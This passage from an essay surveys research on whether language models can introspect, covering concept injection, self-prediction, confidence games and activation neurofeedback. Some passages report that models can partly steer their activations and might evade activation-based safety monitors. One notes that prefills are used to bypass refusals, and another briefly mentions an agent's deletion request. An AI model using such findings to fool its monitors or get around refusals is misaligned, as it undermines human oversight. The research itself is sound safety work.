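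When the researchers replaced the value while the model was running, many reports did not match the new value. Reports about neurons in late layers were no better than chance unless the word was near the end of the text. The models had apparently learned to predict the value from other information. For example, if a neuron usually responds to French, a model can estimate its value by recognising French words, without using the neuron. Training on correct reports, as in the second stage of the GPT-4o experiment, could therefore improve accuracy without making the reports grounded.

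Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by including replaced values in the training. The new loss had three parts:

loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (change in ordinary predictions)

Here w sets the balance between natural and replaced values, and β limits how much the model's ordinary behaviour changes. When the value is random, the model can't predict it from the text, so it has to use the neuron to reduce the second error. After this training, reports followed the replaced values much more closely. They also became more accurate for natural values in unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, where the old shortcuts were less reliable. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training, so a model would need further examples to report on those.

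## Whether a model knows itself better than an outside observer does

Tang and colleagues' models could estimate a neuron's value by recognising French words. An outsider who recognised the same words could have estimated it too, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has special access to its own states. The definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires a model to learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same computation or less.

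In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes the person and shows them the thermometer. The person correctly says they have a fever. The fever caused the report by way of the thermometer, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

Comșa and Shanahan require only accuracy and a causal link, so their lighter definition would accept this report. They don't require special access because some philosophers think that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behavior. If so, human introspection may involve little special access either. Song and colleagues object that there is no point in asking the model if an outside evaluator can learn the same thing from the same text.

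The condition about computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the weights and unlimited computing time could calculate every activation, and no model could do better than that. Sometimes an outsider can outperform the model with little computation. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a disturbance to a model's activations. A simple probe located it 99.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the model's own report.

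### Crazy sentences about murlocs

The model that inferred its own sampling temperature for Comșa and Shanahan was Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, and it needed help. When they simply asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it had no such setting, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. When they told it that it did have one, it correctly judged a temperature of 0.5 to be low, because its replies had been consistent and focused. At 1.5, it again denied having the setting.

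Song and colleagues suspected that such reports depend on the style of the text rather than the temperature. They asked two OpenAI models and two newer Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or one of no particular kind, and repeated the test at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2.

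The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature was. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for imaginary animals than for elephants.

In a second study, each model judged sentences that it or another model had written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's, and they did not beat chance in either case.

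A model is unlikely to detect its temperature by introspection, because temperature affects later forward passes only through the words it helped to choose. The model might still have one advantage over an outside observer, because it can compute how improbable each chosen word was by its own probabilities, and improbable words are more common at high temperatures. The study found no sign that the models used this information, but every score was near chance, so it could easily have missed a small effect. It does show how a model could give a correct report like Gemini's by judging only the style of its text.

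### Grammar and near-twins

A fairer test would use something that a model's own forward passes do compute. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used the probabilities that models give to sentences. They tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They calculated each model's direct preference from its probabilities:

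direct preference = ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2)

If a model assigns the first sentence 20 times the probability of the second, its direct preference is ln 20, or about 3. The researchers also asked the model in several ways which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable. They measured its stated preference by how much more probable it made one answer than the other.

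If a model has access to its own probabilities, the preferences it states should match its own direct preferences better than another model's. But similar models have similar probabilities, so a model could appear to know itself merely because it was compared with a very different one. The researchers therefore included near-twins, copies of an OLMo model trained from different random starting weights.

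The models gave good answers by both methods, but their stated preferences were only weakly related to the preferences implied by their probabilities. On pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's stated preferences matched a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well as its own. After accounting for similarity between models, the researchers found no closer match when both preferences came from the same model. They got the same result when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text, including texts made of nonsense or random words, where no model could rely on knowing the right answer.

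One likely reason is that the key-value cache doesn't store token probabilities, so a model would have to estimate them again and multiply them while reading a question about grammar. Nobody had trained these models to do that. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models, whose probabilities they could not examine, might do better.

### Predicting its own answers

Training on correct reports improved GPT-4o's descriptions of its preferences, and it also helps models predict their own answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour. For example, a model had to give the second character of the answer it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

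The researchers then trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first and tested both models on types of prompt that this training had not included.

| Target of the prediction | Accuracy of the model itself (%) | Accuracy of the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the result can't be explained by one of them being more capable. More data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

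After this training, Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. They gave it no new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Like the result of Guo and colleagues' test, this is evidence against simple memorisation.

The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself. In its middle layers it might work out that it would write "Fuji", and in later layers it might pick out the "u". This would explain why the trained models failed to predict anything that depended on a long answer, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since they could not compose a whole story in one forward pass. They also failed to predict how long their responses would be. Similarly, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*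 (2026) cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1 could not tell how long its own reasoning was.

Similarly, a person can predict what she would order at a new restaurant by imagining the menu and noticing what she wants. No one else can do this for her, but it doesn't necessarily show her why she would choose that dish. Singh and colleagues accept that a model that simulates itself has privileged access. They deny that this is introspection in their stricter sense, because the model only reruns its ordinary computation, without representing anything about it.

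The thermometer criterion may be an even bigger problem for this result. Anyone who can run Llama can ask it to complete the sentence and look at the second letter, which is no harder than asking Llama to predict it. A strict reading of the criterion would therefore exclude self-prediction, although Song and colleagues cite self-prediction as evidence of privileged access. A different objection, from the grammar study, is that GPT-4o and Llama are not near-twins. A near-twin of Llama might simulate it almost as well as Llama does, just as the slightly older Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B's features equally well.

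The advantage also disappeared on a more practical question. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would influence Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Li and colleagues did find that Qwen explained the effects of hints on itself much better than Llama did, but Qwen had to predict the exact answer it would give without the hint, and simulation helps with that. Knowing how assistants generally behave may be enough to guess whether one will give way to pressure.

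Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on models' internal workings in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The small advantage of models' own explanations over borrowed ones fits that conclusion.

### Whether a model knows what it knows

Users would benefit more from a model that could predict whether its answer will be right. Pretraining provides part of what is needed. Suppose a model's favourite answer to a certain kind of question is correct 70% of the time, and treat all the other answers as one alternative. If the model gives its favourite a probability of p, its average loss is:

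−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is 0.76 at p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the rate at which the answer is right. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match its success rates.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that pretrained models were well calibrated in their next-token predictions. But as Binder and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that a model can tell whether it knows something before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer, and compared models' predictions about their own knowledge with other models' predictions about that knowledge. According to Binder and colleagues, the comparison gave mixed but generally positive evidence that models have an advantage in predicting what they themselves know.

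Lindsey and colleagues found part of a mechanism for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead Haiku to say it can't answer are active by default. If Haiku recognises the name in a question, "known entity" features suppress those features. Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it can't find Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer in the question about Batkin, Haiku said he played chess.

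The same mechanism can fail even when researchers don't interfere with it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that other people had written. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model couldn't produce the title of a paper he had written. The features tracked how familiar the person was, not whether the model could answer the question. Singh and colleagues cite research in which people made a similar mistake, judging whether they would remember something by how familiar it seemed.

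Familiarity is also something that an outsider can estimate, because a famous name is likely to be in any model's training data.

### Two games

A model asked how confident it is may imitate the way people express confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this by adapting tests designed for animals, which can't describe their confidence. In the first game, a model could either answer a hard question or pass it to a teammate, after seeing how the teammate did on 50 earlier questions. The team had to get as many right as possible, so the model's best strategy was to pass along the questions it was likely to get wrong.

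Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he knew which ones they got wrong. He controlled for clues that an outsider could use, such as a question's topic, its length and how difficult people found it. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these adjustments, most models still showed some sign of using an internal measure of confidence, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between whether a model had previously answered a question correctly and whether it later chose to answer it was at most 0.3. The correlation with the spread of the model's original probabilities was higher, reaching nearly 0.5 on the multiple-choice questions. Unidentified clues in the questions could explain some of these correlations.

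Models also relied on misleading clues. Several were more likely to hand a question to their teammate if its answer was a number, even though they did better than average on such questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its teammate well enough to score higher than the better of the two would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

The second game tested whether models can anticipate a particular answer. A model saw a question it had answered before, but not the answer it had given, and the prompt told it that this answer was wrong and it should choose another. To follow the instruction reliably, it had to work out what it would have said and then avoid that. Because any new wording can change some answers, Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt, which told the model that its response had been lost:

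score = (change rate − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changed 60% of its answers in the game and 20% with the neutral prompt would score 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, so they changed roughly half of the answers they should have changed but would otherwise have kept.

A model could also raise its score without anticipating anything, by picking an implausible option or by answering more erratically. On both sets of questions that allowed the comparison, only three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, had scores that neither strategy could explain. An interim report on the two games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it picked its original second choice 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones. Random choice among the other three options would give 33%. We would expect the higher rates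 if the model had computed its old answer and rejected it.

A model that acts on its confidence may still describe it badly, as Qwen did with its preferences early in training. The newest model Ackerman tested was GPT-5, released in August 2025. More recent models tended to do better in both games, so models released since then may well do better still.

### Feedback from activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models have access to their own activations, without fine-tuning them. It uses a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback. A person who is afraid of spiders, for instance, might look at pictures of spiders while watching a fear score computed from their brain activity, and try to lower the score.

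For the language-model version, the researchers used short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts. They chose a direction in the model's activations, measured how far each sentence's average activation extended along it, and labelled the sentence 0 or 1 based on that distance. They then showed the model sentences with their labels and asked it to label a new one.

Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best with a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. It did less well with directions without a clear meaning, especially those along which the activations varied little, and its accuracy was well below what was theoretically possible. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their activations, which they called a "metacognitive space".

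They also reported that models can control their activations. When they asked a model to write a new sentence that imitated one of the labels, its activations moved in the matching direction. The activations also moved, though much less, when the researchers supplied the sentence. A model that can control its activations might be able to evade a safety monitor that reads them.

However, a person who saw the examples could work out that moral acts get a 1 without seeing any activations. Singh and colleagues tested whether the models needed their activations in any special way to do the task. First they shuffled the moral labels before using them to find a direction. The new direction was still part of the model's activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the text. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

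For the directions without a clear meaning, simple classifiers matched or beat the model. They were trained on the embeddings of the words in each sentence, before any layer had processed them, so the words alone contained enough information to predict the labels.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). That study measured how strongly a model favoured its own knowledge (that the capital of France is Paris) or a false statement in the prompt (that it is Rome), then asked the model to say which of three levels the measurement fell into. When the measurement was for its own knowledge, Llama-3-70B picked the right level 46% of the time. A classifier that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict, picked the right level 50% of the time.

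These controls remove the evidence for privileged access, but they don't show that models lack it. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a few hundred examples may not be enough to identify an arbitrary direction in that space, even for a learner that could see every activation. A model with privileged access might therefore still fail the shuffled test because the rule is hard to learn.

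Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about control in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They argue that even when Ji-An and colleagues supplied the sentence, the model could have been preparing to write a moral sentence of its own, much as Haiku prepared "rabbit" before it began the line. That preparation would shift the activations even if the model knew nothing about them. So Aoki and colleagues told models to output the same sentence on every turn and to maximise a score, without saying what the score measured. A probe computed the score from the activations, for example as the probability that the sentence was positive, on a scale from 0 to 100. In other sessions they reversed the scale or gave random scores.

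The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models at five depths on positive sentiment, moral acceptability and truth, in sessions of 50 turns. A model that could control the relevant activations should have become more positive when positivity raised the score and less positive when positivity lowered it. In the middle layer, the activations drifted towards positive under all three kinds of scoring. At the last turn, 45 of 120 comparisons differed significantly in the expected direction, but every effect was small and the results varied widely between models.

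The 45 significant results are too many to dismiss as chance, but some of them may not reflect control. Sentiment accounted for 24 of them, and high scores could simply make a model's activations more positive, as praise would. When positivity raises the score, higher scores would lead to more positivity and then to still higher scores. When positivity lowers the score, the same effect would hold positivity down. The two conditions would then diverge even if the model did not know what the probe was measuring.

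Aoki and colleagues suggest that current models may be less able to evade activation monitors than Ji-An and colleagues feared. In ordinary use, though, a model generates its own text, so it can change its activations by writing something different.

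## Models that notice a concept planted in their activations

In the feedback experiments, simple classifiers did as well as Llama because they could predict the labels from the words of each sentence. Researchers can prevent this by adding something to a model's activations that appears nowhere in its text, then asking the model about it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this when they planted concepts in Qwen's cache. Jack Lindsey had introduced the method, called concept injection, in the online version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025.

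### Four criteria

According to Lindsey, a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so it would change if the state did.
- Internality: the state affects the description inside the network, not by way of text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact that it is in this state before or while describing it, instead of turning the state straight into words.

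Internality rules out reports like Gemini's inference of its temperature from its own text.

Metacognitive representation is harder to test. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as most replies to that question would, and the altered activations make "love" the most probable next word. The reply is correct and depends on the model's internal state, but the model may not have represented itself as being in that state before it produced the word.

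Lindsey therefore asked models whether they noticed an unexpected thought. An impulse to write "love" doesn't by itself make "yes" more probable, so to answer "yes" because of the impulse, the network first has to compute some representation of it. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he did not find such a representation in the network.

### Planting "all caps"

To make a vector for "all caps", Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a prompt containing text in capitals and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted its activations for a control prompt. Whatever the network computes in the same way for both prompts cancels out, which leaves a vector v for the difference. To inject the concept, he added this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model processed a new prompt:

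h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a token and α is the strength of the injection. In the new prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the reply. The injection worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

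Without an injection, Opus 4.1 replied that it detected nothing. With the "all caps" vector injected, it immediately reported what appeared to be an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything from which it could infer the injection, and the prompt was the same as in a trial without one. The different answer therefore had to come from its activations.

This argument covers only the detection. The model also called the thought "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments.

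### One trial in five

Lindsey had picked "all caps" as a striking example. For a more systematic test, he made vectors for 50 random words. For each one, he took the activations for "Tell me about" followed by the word and subtracted the average for other words. A second model judged the replies, counting a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

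At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the Claude models Anthropic had released to customers never claimed to detect a thought. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of the same result, but 3% is still far below 20%. Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better or worse.

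When the injection was weak, the model usually denied that there was one. When it was very strong, the concept dominated the reply, and a model injected with "vegetables" wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In another trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", which affected the model's wording but not its report. The model replied that it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

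To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey added the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It did not say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought just as a way to bring up the concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

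The explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But just two of the 50 replies showed any sign that the model had recognised the concept.

### "Bread"

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it produced an output. It uses prefilling, in which a developer or user writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. People sometimes use prefills to get around a model's refusals.

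Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Opus 4.1 normally answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

The model could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using what it had computed before the reply, much of which is still in the key-value cache. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector added while the model processed the sentence. The visible text stayed the same, but the model accepted "bread" as intentional and explained why the word had come to mind.

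He tested this on 50 pairs of sentences and prefilled words. The model disowned the word less often when he had planted the matching concept beforehand, and a vector for a random word had less effect. Planting the matching concept only during the later question did not have a similar effect. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the vector had not simply replaced what the model had read.

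The model's answer therefore depended on its activations before the word appeared, not only on the text. This doesn't prove that it looked up a stored intention. The vector also changed the keys and values for the sentence, so a model that instead recomputed what it would have said might also have produced "bread". Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between these two.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) supports the result without using a concept vector. In one test, a model answered a prompt that left the topic open and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's message with those from a prompt that specified a topic, such as haggis. The model now said its answer had been prefilled, although it had written the whole answer itself.

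Conversely, when the answer did begin with a prefill about haggis, swapping in keys and values from the haggis prompt made the model less likely to report the prefill. Making the swap after the answer was complete was enough, so it changed the model's judgement of the answer without changing the answer itself.

Developers train models to resist out-of-character prefills, so a check of this kind would be useful to an assistant. Lindsey suggests this may help explain why models have it.

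Opus 4.1's answer to "did you mean to say that?" was grounded in its earlier activations, but the reason it gave for saying "bread" was a confabulation, like the reasons people gave for choosing photographs they had actually rejected. Lindsey had planted the concept, and the model had no information about that. The model then seemed to recognise that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it.

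The injection had the most effect on this task at a layer just over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms, so a model good at one may not be good at the other.

He also tested whether an instruction can put a concept into a model's activations. When he asked models to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, their activations aligned with the "aquariums" vector. When he told them not to think about aquariums, the alignment was weaker but usually still higher than for unrelated words. As with the attempts to control activations through feedback, a model's activations could change this way without the model knowing anything about its own states.

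### "Apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main test on two large open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts and left out incoherent replies. At each model's best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

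When Qwen and Llama named the wrong concept, they most often said "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, and the researchers found no connection in meaning between them and the injected concepts. Qwen may have been giving a default answer, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama almost never says "apple" in reply to that request, so its guesses of "apple" are harder to explain.

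Lederman and Mahowald also found that they could change how often Qwen named the concept without much affecting how often it detected an injection. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at later layers. When they continued the injection through the reply, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones often came later, after about 43 words at one layer.

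These results suggest that the model first registers that something is unusual, and that the injected vector then gradually shifts its wording towards the concept. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more probable in any reply. Lindsey makes the same point about his own results, and considers detecting the injection more interesting than naming the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises the later studies as showing that models detect an intervention far more reliably than they identify it.

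Some of the detections are doubtful too. With a strong injection at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It also answered yes in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At many other layers, it claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as it claimed to have received one itself. At the better layers, it claimed to have received an injection more often than it made any of these false claims, so a general willingness to agree with strange statements explains only part of the effect.

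In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between Qwen's claims about itself and its claims about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this after noticing that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it claimed to detect injections about as rarely as it had for the other model.

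Small models may not actually detect injected concepts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used control questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and concluded that injections made small models more likely to answer "yes" in general.

### Detection that the answer denies

A model's denial can also be misleading. Without an explanatory document in the prompt, the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested almost always said it detected nothing. The researchers looked for signs of detection earlier in the network with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there.

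After an injection, the probability of "yes" measured this way came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models. In trials where a model denied detecting anything, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. For ordinary questions with the answer no, injections lowered this ratio.

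The intermediate readings also contained information about the concept. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, a reading at layer 62 identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". The injection had ended before the question and the answer was a number, so the injection wasn't simply making the model more likely to say a particular word. Lederman and Mahowald object that traces of a concept can remain in the cache without the model recognising them as an injected thought, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

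The model was more accurate when asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. It distinguished trials with an injection from those without one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and adding meaningless filler text raised this to 84%. But a model could answer this vaguer question from the concept's ordinary effects on its processing, without detecting that anything had happened to it. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as a change to the weights worked about as well as an accurate one, so the model apparently couldn't identify the kind of intervention.

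### A two-stage circuit in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injections. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39% of the injections with no false alarms. They then used transcoders, as in the study of Haiku, to look for the features responsible.

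Researchers found a group of features that promote the answer "no", which they call gates. The gates are most active when no concept is injected, and become less active when researchers add a concept vector or its opposite. A single feature can't produce this pattern by itself because it measures activations along only one direction. As the injection goes from strongly negative to strongly positive, the feature's activity can rise or fall, but it can't peak in the middle.

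Two stages of features can produce the peak. Let s be the strength of the injection. If one feature computes max(0, s) and another computes max(0, −s), a later feature can subtract both:

gate = max(0, 1 − max(0, s) − max(0, −s))

The gate is 1 when s = 0, and 0 when s is 1 or −1. Gemma's circuit is much larger but works on the same principle. Its first stage consists of hundreds of thousands of features that the researchers call evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as the injection pushes activations in a particular direction. Some are related to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to general properties of text, such as interjections. The evidence carriers are mostly in the layers just after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

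Macar and colleagues tested the circuit by changing it. When they injected a concept but reset the main gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

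So Gemma's report depends on whether the gates are off, and it can be false if something else turns them off. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a concept, resetting the gates reduced how often it named the concept from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting and naming are largely separate.

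The circuit also helps to rule out the idea that certain concept vectors happen to point towards "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. If pointing towards "yes" were the whole explanation, a vector and its opposite could not both produce that answer.

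### What post-training adds and hides

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. Lindsey had found similar results with pretrained Claude models, none of which did better than their false-alarm rates.

Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training, to find out which stage lets the model distinguish the two kinds of trial. It first did so after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The researchers then trained the copy from just before DPO in several ways.

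| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| Rejected replies only | −16.2 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative number means that the model claimed to detect thoughts more often when there were none than when there were some. The model had to learn from the contrast between good and bad replies, because seeing only good ones was not enough. Training on any one area of the data produced some improvement, so the subject of the replies mattered little. Macar and colleagues don't know why the contrast has this effect. The model may, in part, be learning to stop claiming to detect thoughts that aren't there, which it must do before its reports of injections can be useful.

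Post-training can also teach a model to deny noticing a concept that was planted. In many models, refusals of harmful requests depend largely on one direction in the activations. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma and used a weaker injection, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They hypothesize that learning to refuse also teaches a model to deny having thoughts or internal states.

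If half the trials contained an injection, 47% of the unmodified model's denials at this strength would be wrong, so a denial is almost no evidence that nothing was injected. About 90% of the modified model's claims of detection would be right. But if only one trial in 100 contained an injection, about 92% of its claims would be false alarms. Using such reports to detect tampering would require a much lower false-alarm rate.

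Training can improve detection without this drawback. Macar and colleagues trained a single extra vector on examples of correct reports. It raised detection of 100 new concepts by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. They think the vector mainly made the model more likely to report what its existing circuit had detected. They also cite a study in which Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy, although this training weakened the models' refusals.

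### A misleading prompt

Singh and colleagues agree that models can't detect an injection from the text alone, but they question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's test, an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model that could tell only that something was odd would give the same answers as one that could tell someone had altered its activations.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but used a misleading prompt. In it, they told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials when they could choose only between "injected thought" and "no injected thought".

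The models had no way to report a strange prompt, so "injected thought" may have been the closest answer they could give. The researchers therefore added a third answer option, for manipulation through the text. Llama scored near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found their circuit, also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

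Singh and colleagues could not test Claude this way because they had no access to its activations. Lindsey found that Claude models could name a concept he planted while they read a sentence, and could also copy the sentence correctly, so they did not confuse the concept with the text. But he didn't ask them to distinguish an injection from a prompt that pushed them towards the same concept.

The circuit in Gemma doesn't answer this objection. It is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states rather than on a general tendency to say yes. But its gates switch off for many kinds of disturbance, as we would expect from a general anomaly detector, which is also the term Macar and colleagues use. Researchers could give Gemma the misleading prompt and measure its gates. If the gates switched off, the same circuit would explain both the correct and the mistaken reports.

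The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large would often be right without representing anything about its own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies Lindsey's criteria and argues that detecting an anomaly does count, provided that the report is grounded and internal and doesn't directly translate the change into an answer.

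The weaker claim seems right for the better-tested models. A model that reports an injection has some information that a reader of the transcript lacks, although it may be wrong about where the disturbance came from. Similarly, if Anna feels sick after lunch, she knows something about her body that her friend can't see, even if she doesn't know whether the soup caused it.

### From noticing to explaining

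Most of the causes that users ask about are part of a model's normal processing. Haiku used its usual method when it added 36 and 59, and a model that changes its answer because a professor recommends a different one is responding to text in its usual way. A circuit that detects unusual activations would not activate in either case, so a model could detect every injected concept and still wrongly explain that it added the numbers by carrying the one.

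The check that Lindsey found with "bread" is more relevant because it compares an output with what the network computed beforehand. It could help a model recognise text that someone else had put into its reply. The PocketOS agent might also have used it to work out whether the deletion request was its own, but Crane already knew that. He wanted to know what had led to the request, and when Opus 4.1 tried to answer that kind of question about "bread", it made up a reason.

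A model may not report a state even when that state affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted a "pain" state, meaning a pattern of activations, whether or not the model feels anything. The state changed what the model did, and researchers could read it from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model reported pain no more often than in matched controls, however they asked, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

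## Which internal contents a model can put into words

The planted "pain" state changed what a model did but didn't appear in its reports, so a model can evidently put only some of what it computes into words. To find that part, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built the Jacobian lens, which they described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The tool lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

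### How the lens works

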